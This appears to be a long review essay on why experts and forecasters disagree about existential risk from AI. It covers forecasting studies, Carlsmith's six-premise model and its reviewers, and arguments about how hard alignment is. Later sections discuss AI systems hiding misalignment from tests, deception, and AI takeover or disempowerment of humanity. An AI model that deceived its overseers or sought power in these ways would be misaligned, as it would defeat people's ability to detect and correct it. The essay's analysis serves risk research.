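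The same reasoning explains why some cruxes should push the groups apart. Concerned participants would become much less worried if the named alignment researchers halved their estimates. The sceptics thought this very unlikely, so on their view the concerned group will probably see no such change and become more worried as a result.

The METR question and the others in the table run until 2030. METR could report the dangerous capabilities earlier, but a negative answer is only possible once the deadline passes. Most of the expected convergence depends on a negative answer, so it is too early to test the study's main prediction.

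People may dispute the eventual answer. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that one criterion would be much harder to meet than the others for models that need specialised hardware and servers. Participants may also have imagined different events. A person who expects dangerous AI may picture a system resisting a government's attempts to shut it down, while a sceptic may picture one that barely passes a test. Even the concerned participants disagreed about what a positive result would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was closer, while others would be reassured that the tests had caught the problem in time.

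With only eleven people in each group, most of the differences between cruxes could be due to chance. The concerned group's median probability on the METR question was 40% in the quick forecasts, where the wording was slightly different, and 25% when they had about an hour to think. That change is much larger than the 1.2 points by which the crux should narrow the gap. The organisers also never asked how people would respond if several surprising things happened together, so events up to 2030 could together close much more of the gap even if a single crux closes only 5% of it.

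### Expectations for the next thousand years

The two groups were much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and more kinds of harm. The sceptics put the chance of AI doing severe damage to humanity within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Severe damage meant extinction, the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI, or average well-being falling below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse.

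These figures don't show whether the longer period or the broader definition mattered more. A separate question about AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100 suggests that a broader definition alone doesn't bring the two groups' estimates together. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, so the sceptics' low estimates for existential catastrophe didn't merely reflect an expectation that a few people would survive. The ratio between the medians is far smaller than for existential catastrophe, but the difference, 31 percentage points, is larger.

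The sceptics expected the danger to come later than the concerned participants did. The median sceptic gave a 90% probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when asked when AI will displace humans as the main force that determines the future, the median sceptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant said 2045. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that many tasks would continue to require people. These arguments only partly explain why the sceptics expected AI to surpass humans at nearly all cognitive work by 2100 but not to displace them for another three and a half centuries. The organisers list that gap as a question for future research.

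A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that "displace" could cover very different futures, such as people following the advice of AI systems that truly represent their interests, or people gradually turning themselves into artificial intelligences. If the groups had different futures in mind, the wording explains some of the 405-year difference, but the ambiguity would have to be extreme to explain all of it.

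The same reader objected to the project's focus on extinction, and thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. Like the tournament's extinction question, the main question leaves out permanent AI rule over a surviving population, unless the economy also collapses. The study therefore doesn't directly measure how much the two groups disagree about losing control of AI.

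### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues also trace the disagreement to views that have little to do with AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans reached them. Both groups were reasoning from history, but after eight weeks of discussion they hadn't established which precedent applies to AI.

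The two groups also disagreed about which kinds of argument to trust. The concerned group was willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics thought such arguments were a poor guide to the future and wanted demonstrations. This would explain why each side could describe the other's case without being persuaded by it.

The evidence for this explanation is less direct than for the others, because it comes mainly from the organisers' interpretation of what participants wrote and said. The organisers also wondered whether personality played a part, since the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines. But the groups also differed in profession and social circle, and a comparison of 22 people can't separate these influences.

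### An hour of argument at Harvard

People who haven't spent months on the question may be easier to persuade. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and attendees estimated the risk before and after the event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that training on human writing might make language models easier to align. The audience asked questions at the end.

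*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports the answers of the 89 people, out of about 180 attendees, who completed surveys both before and after the event. They chose among seven probability ranges for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies continue largely unimpeded. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range after the event, six chose a lower one, and 54 gave the same answer twice.

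| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, which supports the idea that hearing the arguments can make people worried. We can conclude very little from the "expert" row, because only two people in it changed their answers and all participants rated their own expertise. Those who knew more did not start with significantly different estimates, so the event didn't simply bring newcomers' estimates into line with those of the experts.

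Because people chose to attend, the result doesn't show how those who find the subject silly would respond. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. Nobody repeated the survey weeks later to see whether the change lasted, and no control group heard an equally good talk by a sceptic, which might have moved the newcomers just as far in the other direction.

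### Which premises people dispute

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the disagreement by comparing what people say when they defend their views. In *Why They Disagree*, they used language models to analyse interviews about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, recorded between 2018 and 2026, which let them compare people who had never debated each other.

Two models independently summarised each guest's statements about the risks and effects of AI, and a third combined the summaries. The models then broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, adding any premises that the speaker had apparently taken for granted. They labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. For existential risk, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones, which gave 9,182 pairs after Koçak and colleagues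 excluded pairs in which both conclusions came from the same person. The models classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory and searched for the "root" disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the others were settled.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
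| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements were about how AI works or what will happen. Yampolskiy and LeCun, whose views on doom are about as far apart as any, both consider extinction unacceptable but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world with many good AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure by a bad one. The pessimists' most common argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. Optimists most often replied that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, or that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave living things.

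The low share for facts depends on how the models classified them. An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* had no separate category for forecasts. Together, present facts, past facts and forecasts make up nearly the same share of the premises (49%) as of the root disagreements (45%). The finding about cause and effect doesn't depend on this choice.

Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that people often leave their values unstated, which could hide moral disagreements. They used the models to infer these values, and speakers had only implied 42.5% of the value judgements in the whole set of interviews. The method can detect disputes about values, since these were more prominent when guests discussed whether AI companions can replace human relationships. But the inferences relied on the assumption that each speaker's argument was coherent, and a speaker's actual reason for a belief may not be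 the premise that would make the argument coherent.

Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had any reservation about 196 of them. That check didn't test whether the models correctly identified where two arguments conflict or labelled the type of conflict correctly. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because they may make the same mistakes. The thousands of pairs also reuse fewer than 200 conclusions, but Koçak and colleagues allowed for this in their statistics, and the main results for existential risk held up. Podcast guests are also not a representative sample of experts.

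They regard the 2023 adversarial collaboration as independent support, because it also found that causal beliefs and forecasts mattered more than moral conflict. But labelling premises can't capture disagreement about how far to trust an argument with many steps. Two people could find every premise plausible and still reach very different probabilities, because one of them loses more confidence with each step. In the collaboration, the sceptics said extinction would require many things to go wrong, and a concerned participant replied that survival would require many things to go right.

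## Step-by-step probability models and how they spread estimates

In a step-by-step model, a forecaster lists the events that would lead to a catastrophe and estimates the probability of each one, assuming all the earlier events have happened. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence. Comparing two forecasters' estimates for each step is one way to find where they disagree.

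Small differences at each step compound in such a model. Someone who gives each of six steps a 90% chance gets a total of 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Someone who gives each step 50% gets 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. Their totals differ by a factor of about 34, even though their estimates for each step differ by less than a factor of two.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known model of this kind is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), an Open Philanthropy report. The model concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people. The table gives Carlsmith's probability for each premise by 2070, assuming the earlier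 ones are true, and the running product.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines: building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
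| 4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for AI takeovers that don't fit all six premises, and he expected the figure to be higher for any later date. He also called the estimate unstable. When he entered the lowest and highest values he found reasonable for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but his note announcing the change didn't include new values for the premises.

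### How other people filled in the same premises

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft, and Carlsmith published twelve of their responses as *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The reviewers included Nate Soares, the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace, and the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put nearly the same questions to 21 superforecasters. Everyone considered the same outcome, reached by the same route and date, so these answers are the best evidence of how much disagreement remains when the question is held fixed.

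All figures in the table are percentages. The total is each reviewer's own overall estimate, which doesn't always equal the product of the premises.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | – | 95 | 95 for the last three together | – | – | >77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
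| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
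| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | >99 | 50 | – | >80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | <0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The totals run from about one in five million to more than 77%. Even without the two lowest, the highest is nearly 200 times the lowest remaining one. Changing the definition of doom can multiply one person's estimate by three or four, so differing definitions can't be the main reason for this spread.

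The reviewers may have understood the same wording differently. Carlsmith suspected that the anonymous computer scientist had misread the last premise, and he acknowledged that people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently. The reviewers also weren't a random sample, and they answered between 2021 and 2023, so their views, especially on timelines, may have changed.

### Which premises produce the spread

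Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, mostly because of two premises. Thorstad gave 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment, while Carlsmith gave 40% for both. These two differences alone lower the total by a factor of 32,000.

Eight other reviewers also gave a number for every premise. On a logarithmic scale, each reviewer's six answers add up to their total instead of multiplying, so we can work out how much of the variation comes from each premise. Disempowerment and alignment difficulty each account for about 25%, timelines for 20%, high-impact failures for 17%, catastrophe for 11%, and incentives for 2%. These shares are rough because there are only eight reviewers. For example, the anonymous software engineer's answer of 10% accounts for about a third of the share for high-impact failures.

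For example, the product of Kokotajlo's answers is 84 times that of Aschenbrenner's, although their answers on any single premise differ by less than a factor of five. Kokotajlo's figure is 4.75 times as high for disempowerment, about three times as high for timelines, and between one and two times as high for each of the other premises.

Agreement about alignment would not bring these eight people's estimates close together. Multiplying the probabilities each person gave for the premises produces totals from 0.4% to 44%. If they all adopted Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty and changed nothing else, the totals would still run from 0.5% to 23%. If they were instead all certain that someone could build such systems by 2070, the range would be 1.4% to 57%. Each change would more than halve the ratio between the highest and lowest estimates, but would still leave it above 40.

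The superforecasters thought alignment was more likely to be hard than Carlsmith did (58% against 40%), but their estimate of the total risk was a fifth of his. They mostly expected people to prevent a trillion-dollar failure, or to contain one if it happened. The anonymous software engineer similarly gave an 80% chance that alignment would be hard but only a 10% chance of high-impact failures, expecting early accidents to prompt corrections. Better evidence about how hard alignment is might not raise the risk estimates of people who hold this view.

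Some of the disagreement is about values. The superforecasters' median probability for the last premise, that permanently losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe, was only 40%. Aschenbrenner gave it 50%, partly because he thought the values of uncorrected AI systems would probably be only slightly wrong, and might even be better than human ones.

The superforecasters' 1% also depends on the deadline. They separately gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' reviews did not change Carlsmith's views much. He found few of their arguments persuasive and was unsure how far to trust their forecasts of events this distant.

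### Whether long chains bias the answer downwards

The most common complaint about this method is what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". He and others argue that you can make almost any event look unlikely by breaking it into enough steps. Carlsmith lists three ways this could happen in his own model.

When forecasters estimate the probability of a later step, they may fail to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is dangerous, in which case each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening, and a 50% chance that it is safe, in which case each has a 10% chance. Before anything happens, each step looks 50% likely, and a forecaster who multiplies the six probabilities gets 1.6%. But if the first step happens, the world is probably dangerous, and the forecaster should raise the probabilities of the later steps towards 90%. The correct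 probability that all six steps happen is about 27%, seventeen times as high.

People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the final estimate. A commenter on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* pointed out that anyone could add a dozen silly conditions, such as the universe not collapsing in the meantime. Ten such conditions at 99% each would cut the estimate by about a tenth.

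A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false. For instance, an AI system that lacks one of the three properties might still seek power, or somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. The product of the premises' probabilities is therefore a lower bound on the total risk from power-seeking AI.

Carlsmith accepts these points but does not think they justify abandoning the method. A short argument can hide steps that a long one makes visible, and some events do require many things to happen. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is a weak check, because he chose the numbers to be consistent with his longer version and was already used to thinking in six premises.

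The reviews contain some better evidence of a downward bias. Garfinkel was surprised that his answers multiplied to 0.4%, since he would have guessed a couple of per cent. Kokotajlo's answers multiplied to 44%, but he gave 65% overall, partly because he worried about this fallacy.

Bates made a larger comparison in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 entry to an essay competition, by asking 42 people interested in AI risk about a version of Carlsmith's steps that had no deadline and assumed the invention of AGI. Multiplying the group's average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, while the average was 23.2% when Bates asked for the probability directly. For the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The direct answers were higher by a quarter to a third, which supports the complaint, but a bias of this size explains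 very little of a hundredfold disagreement. The direct answers could also be the mistaken ones, since people giving them may overlook steps that could fail.

### Whether survival needs many things to go right

Soares objects to both the number of steps in Carlsmith's argument and its direction. In Carlsmith's model, six things must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. Soares thinks instead that many things must go right for humanity to survive. He expects society to respond so incompetently that humanity could fail even if alignment isn't especially hard. He also doubts that accidents will give much warning, because only a narrow range of AI systems would be capable of enormous damage but still weak enough for people to stop. He reached his estimate of 77% by merging Carlsmith's premises into three and multiplying their probabilities (85% × 95% × 95%).

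To see why the direction matters, suppose humanity survives only if researchers solve alignment in time, the leading companies use the solution, and governments stop anyone who doesn't use it. Someone who gives each of these an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, will put survival at 51% and catastrophe at 49%. The same person might give Carlsmith's premises similarly moderate probabilities and put catastrophe below 10%.

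Lifland raised the related concern that modeling how a catastrophe would happen can make it easy to forget that every developer has to avoid one. If ten companies each have an independent 95% chance of deploying their systems safely, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60%.

In principle it makes no difference whether a model estimates the probability of survival or of catastrophe, because the two must add up to 100%. Carlsmith restated his premises as ways to avoid disaster and got a 95% chance of avoiding it. But people don't answer perfectly consistently, and the framing affects which possibilities they remember to include.

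A list of requirements for survival is as easy to pad as a list of steps towards disaster. Anyone who adds a requirement has to show that failing to meet it would be fatal even if everything else went well. In Lifland's case, this means arguing that one unsafe system could overcome all the safe ones and the people using them. Each additional route to catastrophe also needs its own argument and probability, and only the part of that probability that doesn't overlap with existing routes adds to the total. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* reports a discussion in which participants thought Carlsmith's model was biased towards optimism, but did not think switching to a model with the opposite bias was the solution.

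### A model with two routes to disaster

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the risk differently. They use four probabilities, each of which assumes that the events before it on the same path have happened:

- *p*₁: transformative AI arrives within the chosen period.
- *p*₂: it takes over the most important decisions, and people can no longer intervene.
- *p*₃: its goals are misaligned from the start.
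- *p*₄: its goals are aligned at first, but it can't correct them when circumstances change or a mistake comes to light.

A takeover here can be peaceful, with people handing over decisions because AI makes them faster and better. It leads to doom, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, if the AI is misaligned from the start or if it becomes misaligned later. Adding the two routes gives:

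p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates for these four probabilities, so they made up nine scenarios whose totals roughly match well-known public estimates. They warn against attributing the inputs to the people who gave those estimates.

| Scenario | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 95% | 100% | 100% | – | 95% |
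| Chances Are Slim | 90% | 95% | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| 20% for Alignment or Control | 95% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 73% |
| Aligned ASI Possible | 70% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.38% |
| We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI | 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |

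People can give almost the same p(doom) for different reasons. "Machines of Loving Grace" and "Grok Will Know Better" both treat transformative AI as certain and put p(doom) at 20% and 15%, respectively. In the first, safety comes mainly from people staying in control, while in the second, AI probably takes over but probably has good goals. Someone who believed the first would be far more alarmed to learn that people were losing control than someone who believed the second.

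The "Radically Agnostic" scenario shows how much a model's structure affects its estimate. Answering 50% to every question gives 19% in this model but only 1.6% with Carlsmith's six premises, although the person has expressed the same ignorance both times. Grossi (2025) makes a related point in *What are the odds?* about a model in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and disaster. He argues that someone who is indifferent about each layer should give a higher probability of doom than the model first suggests, because of how the layers depend on one another. Answering 50% at every step is therefore not neutral, since the choice of steps influences the result.

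### Uncertainty about the inputs

Most people who fill in a model like Carlsmith's are unsure of their numbers. Bates shows why the errors don't cancel out, even when some numbers are too high and others too low. If four steps have a 60% chance each and a fifth has only 10%, the total is 1.3%. A sixth step with a 100% chance would leave that total unchanged, so it can't compensate for the low one.

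Bates used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed to estimate how likely we are to be alone in the universe. For each step, a computer picked one of the 42 survey answers at random, then multiplied the picks together. After 5,000 repetitions, just over half of the results were below 3%, while about one in 20 were at least 50%. The simple mean roughly matched the competition organisers' estimate of 15%, but Bates's headline figure of 1.6% was a geometric mean, which gives high results much less influence.

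A simplified example shows why the mean and median differ. Suppose the probability of each of six steps is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, independently of the others. In the median case, three steps are at 90% and three at 10%, which multiply to 0.07%. The mean is 1.6%, more than twenty times as high, because a few combinations with mostly high values raise it. Someone could truthfully describe the risk as "most likely below 0.1%" or "1.6% on average".

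The mean is the relevant figure for deciding how much risk to accept. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 31%, the probability of a catastrophe is 16%, and an insurer who charged for only a 1% risk would lose money. Bates's result is therefore not a reason for people to lower their p(doom) to 1.6%. Because the average comes largely from a minority of very dangerous possibilities, the result suggests that learning which kind of world we live in could be very valuable.

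The simulation also combined answers from different people as if the steps were unrelated. In the reviews of Carlsmith's report, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave high probabilities for nearly every premise. Mixing answers this way splits up such consistently pessimistic views, so very high overall estimates appear less often than they do among real people.

Bates then compared the simulations that came out below 3% with those above 35%. Apart from deliberate misuse, the step that best distinguished them was whether an AI system that had gained some power could go on to disempower humanity. The self-described experts put this at 76% on average, compared with 57% for all 42 respondents. The two averages were much closer on the other steps. As in Carlsmith's reviews, much of the disagreement was about whether people could still stop a misaligned system, not only about whether they would build one.

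People also disagree about how to combine forecasts. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* defended the geometric mean of odds as a good default when forecasters are equally well informed, but mentioned exceptions and objections from Ord. For example, forecasts of 1% and 50% are odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 1. The square root of the product of these odds, converted back to a probability, is about 9%, while the simple mean of the two forecasts is 25.5%.

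## Technical arguments that alignment is hard or easy

Carlsmith's reviewers gave probabilities from 0.1% to 95% for the premise that alignment is hard. Most of the published arguments concern four questions: whether training gives AI systems the goals their developers intend, whether failures appear while people can still correct them, whether people can judge the work of systems more capable than they are, and whether very capable AI would pursue goals in ways nobody can contain.

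Yudkowsky gives a pessimistic answer to all four. In 2022 he published a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He is pessimistic even by a low standard for success, since he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He does think alignment is possible in principle. If people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with the simple ideas that turned out to work, he thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His view therefore fits level 8 or 9 on Martin's scale, where success requires new theory or an alternative to deep learning, rather than level 10 (impossible). According to *The Problem*, MIRI's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

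### What training puts into a system

Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers so that its outputs score better, rather than by writing goals into it. Yudkowsky argues that a system can score well without wanting what the score measures. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection selected our ancestors only for how well they passed on their genes, but people ended up wanting many other things and using contraception. He adds that false beliefs lead to failed predictions, which training corrects, whereas nothing corrects a wrong goal that produces good behaviour during training. He therefore expects a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does.

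Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human evolution is a bad comparison for AI development. The "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in AI capability that alignment methods fail to keep up with, much as human abilities suddenly outgrew what evolution had selected for. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion small updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Before culture, everything a brain learned was lost when its owner died. If culture preserved just one ten-thousandth of it, human knowledge would still grow about 100,000 times faster than evolution could accumulate information. Pope argues that AI developers can't get a similar jump by starting to preserve lost learning, because they already spend most of their computing power on training one large model directly.

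Pope also disputes the lesson about goals that others draw from contraception. He argues that people today, whose brains learned in the modern environment from the start, are more like a new model trained on different data than like ancient humans who finished training and then moved to a new environment. In his view, to repeat evolution's failure, developers would have to create a learning process inside the AI whose goals have nothing to do with human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and never supervise it.

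*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that an event can still be a useful precedent even if we understand why it happened. Pope's explanation may also be incomplete, since songbirds, whales and other animals pass on learned behaviour but haven't progressed as rapidly as humans did. But Pope's argument seriously weakens the case for using evolution to predict how suddenly or how badly AI training will fail. Pope still thinks very fast progress is possible if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data, but expects that developers can test existing systems for the dangers of both.

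None of this shows that training produces the intended goals. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano accepts that a sufficiently capable AI could score well in training with a very wide range of motives, because scoring well would help it keep its influence. He prefers a comparison with animal breeding. He thinks people bred to be friendly and accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the whole range of present human behaviour, and that careful breeding might fail only at abilities far beyond ours.

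Pope and Nora Belrose are more optimistic than Christiano and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a critique by the researcher Steven Byrnes, quotes their main arguments. They argue that most children grow up reasonably pro-social even though parents can influence a child's brain only from outside, while developers can read and change every weight in a model. They also argue that if a model were secretly planning to kill its developers, gradient descent would dismantle the circuits responsible and reuse them to improve the model's performance.

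Byrnes thinks children's kindness comes mostly from evolution, not from their parents. He thinks the innate drives behind it would probably take hundreds of lines of code to describe, and nobody knows what they are. He also points out that people can have a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. His larger objection is that Pope and Belrose's evidence comes from language models, while he expects the most powerful AI to learn more like a brain, changing its weights as it thinks. Developers could not then repeat an experiment on the same system, because the first run would have changed it. If future systems resemble language models, he finds many of both the optimistic and the pessimistic claims plausible. Belrose replied that the optimistic arguments apply to almost any AI whose developers can adjust its weights directly.

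Access to the weights gives developers an advantage over parents, but it doesn't guarantee that training will remove a bad goal. Gradient descent removes a hidden goal only if the goal makes the model score worse. A goal that barely affects the score, or that gives the model a reason to score well, would survive. Developers would then need to find it by reading the weights, and *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a short reply by Soares, notes that having a model's weights is very different from understanding them.

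Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book again argues that training will produce a tangle of strange drives. Carlsmith has replied that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. So they disagree partly about how closely an AI's values need to match ours. Yudkowsky sees problems with both of the targets he considers. He thinks an AI that wants what humanity would want on reflection is too complicated to get right on the first attempt, and that letting people correct it conflicts with how a goal-directed system reasons.

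In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger separates the ways in which training could go wrong. In early 2024 he had estimated the chance that each would be a catastrophic problem, and nearly two years later he reviewed the evidence:

| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | View in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 5–10% | 1–5%, because large models have remained predictors and not become agents |
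| Training by reward that brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Extensive training by reward on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and has hardly begun |

If the three problems were independent, the 2024 figures would give a 32–43% chance of at least one catastrophic problem. Updating only the first estimate lowers this to 29–39%. The best news of those two years therefore reduces the overall risk by only about three percentage points, because Hubinger never thought most of the danger came from the first problem.

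People who accept Pope and Belrose's case would put the difficulty of alignment at levels 1 to 3 of Martin's scale, where feedback on behaviour is enough. Those who think a model can behave perfectly in training for the wrong reasons would put it at level 4 or higher.

### Learning before the first critical try

Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. Yudkowsky argues that this method stops working once an AI can kill everyone, because nobody would survive the first serious failure to fix it. People can study weaker systems, but some problems may not appear in them. For example, an AI can't seriously consider overthrowing its developers until it has a real chance of succeeding. He also expects capability to rise so quickly at some point that many safeguards fail together.

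Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn a great deal before then. He argues that because companies train AI systems to produce impressive results, training will select against any system that hides its abilities and waits. Before any system can design lethal nanotechnology, others will therefore have done things only slightly less impressive. He also expects AI to improve AI gradually, by doing ordinary research, so he thinks it will become useful for alignment before it becomes uncontrollable.

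Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree more specifically about deception. Yudkowsky supposes that alignment problems appear one after another as systems improve, with deception about halfway along the list, so half of the problems would first appear in systems that may already be hiding them. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance and, if they solve it, can then study the later problems in systems that no longer hide them. He adds that the later problems make no difference if researchers fail, because deception alone is fatal. This is a good answer if researchers can tell whether they have succeeded, but a failed solution to deception might look exactly like a working one.

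Christiano expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures in the market won't force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he put the risk at around 10% and guessed that a good theoretical understanding and many well-informed people might reduce it to 5%.

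Gradual progress could also end in a jump. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* thinks AI may improve predictably until it can do research on its own, then advance quickly to superintelligence unless someone intervenes. People who hope to use human-level systems for defence would have to halt development between those two stages, which the commenter sees as the difficult part.

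A gradual path can also end badly. *It's 2030 and we fucked up*, an online discussion, compares the story of Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, with the AI 2027 scenario. In AI 2027, companies build a series of increasingly capable systems, and in one of its two endings AI kills nearly everyone. One participant finds AI 2027 more realistic because it depends less on a sudden jump, and expects to see warning signs if events take that course. Another agrees, and believes it is basically what will happen.

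Warning signs help only if developers can still see them when the stakes are high. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. It accepts that tests miss some problems, but treats the gap between how aligned models look and how aligned they are as limited. A critic replied that companies keep training against the failures they can see, so their models will look aligned whether or not they are.

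For example, suppose that 20 of 100 candidate models misbehave openly and another 10 hide their misalignment. If developers reject every model they catch, the observed rate of misbehaviour will fall from 20% to zero. But 10 of the remaining 80 models are still misaligned, so testing has reduced the true rate of misalignment only from 30% to 12.5%.

Hubinger gives a reason to expect hidden misalignment to become more common. A language model learns to imitate many characters, and later training strengthens those that score well. A weak model plays a superintelligent character badly, so training favours less capable characters based on fictional AIs, whose misbehaviour can be as crude as blackmail. A stronger model can play the superintelligent character well. If that character is misaligned, it will probably be much better at hiding its misalignment. This argument doesn't show that training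 will select the misaligned character over an aligned one.

Someone who expects small, visible failures to continue until AI is very capable can rate the difficulty as high as level 7, because experiments remain useful up to that point. Yudkowsky's answer implies level 8 or above.

### Judging work that people could not do

Hubinger thinks developers haven't yet faced the problem of overseeing systems smarter than themselves. People may need another model's help to review a long record of a model's actions, but only because there is so much to read. When people can no longer understand the actions, they will have no reliable way to judge whether they are right or wrong.

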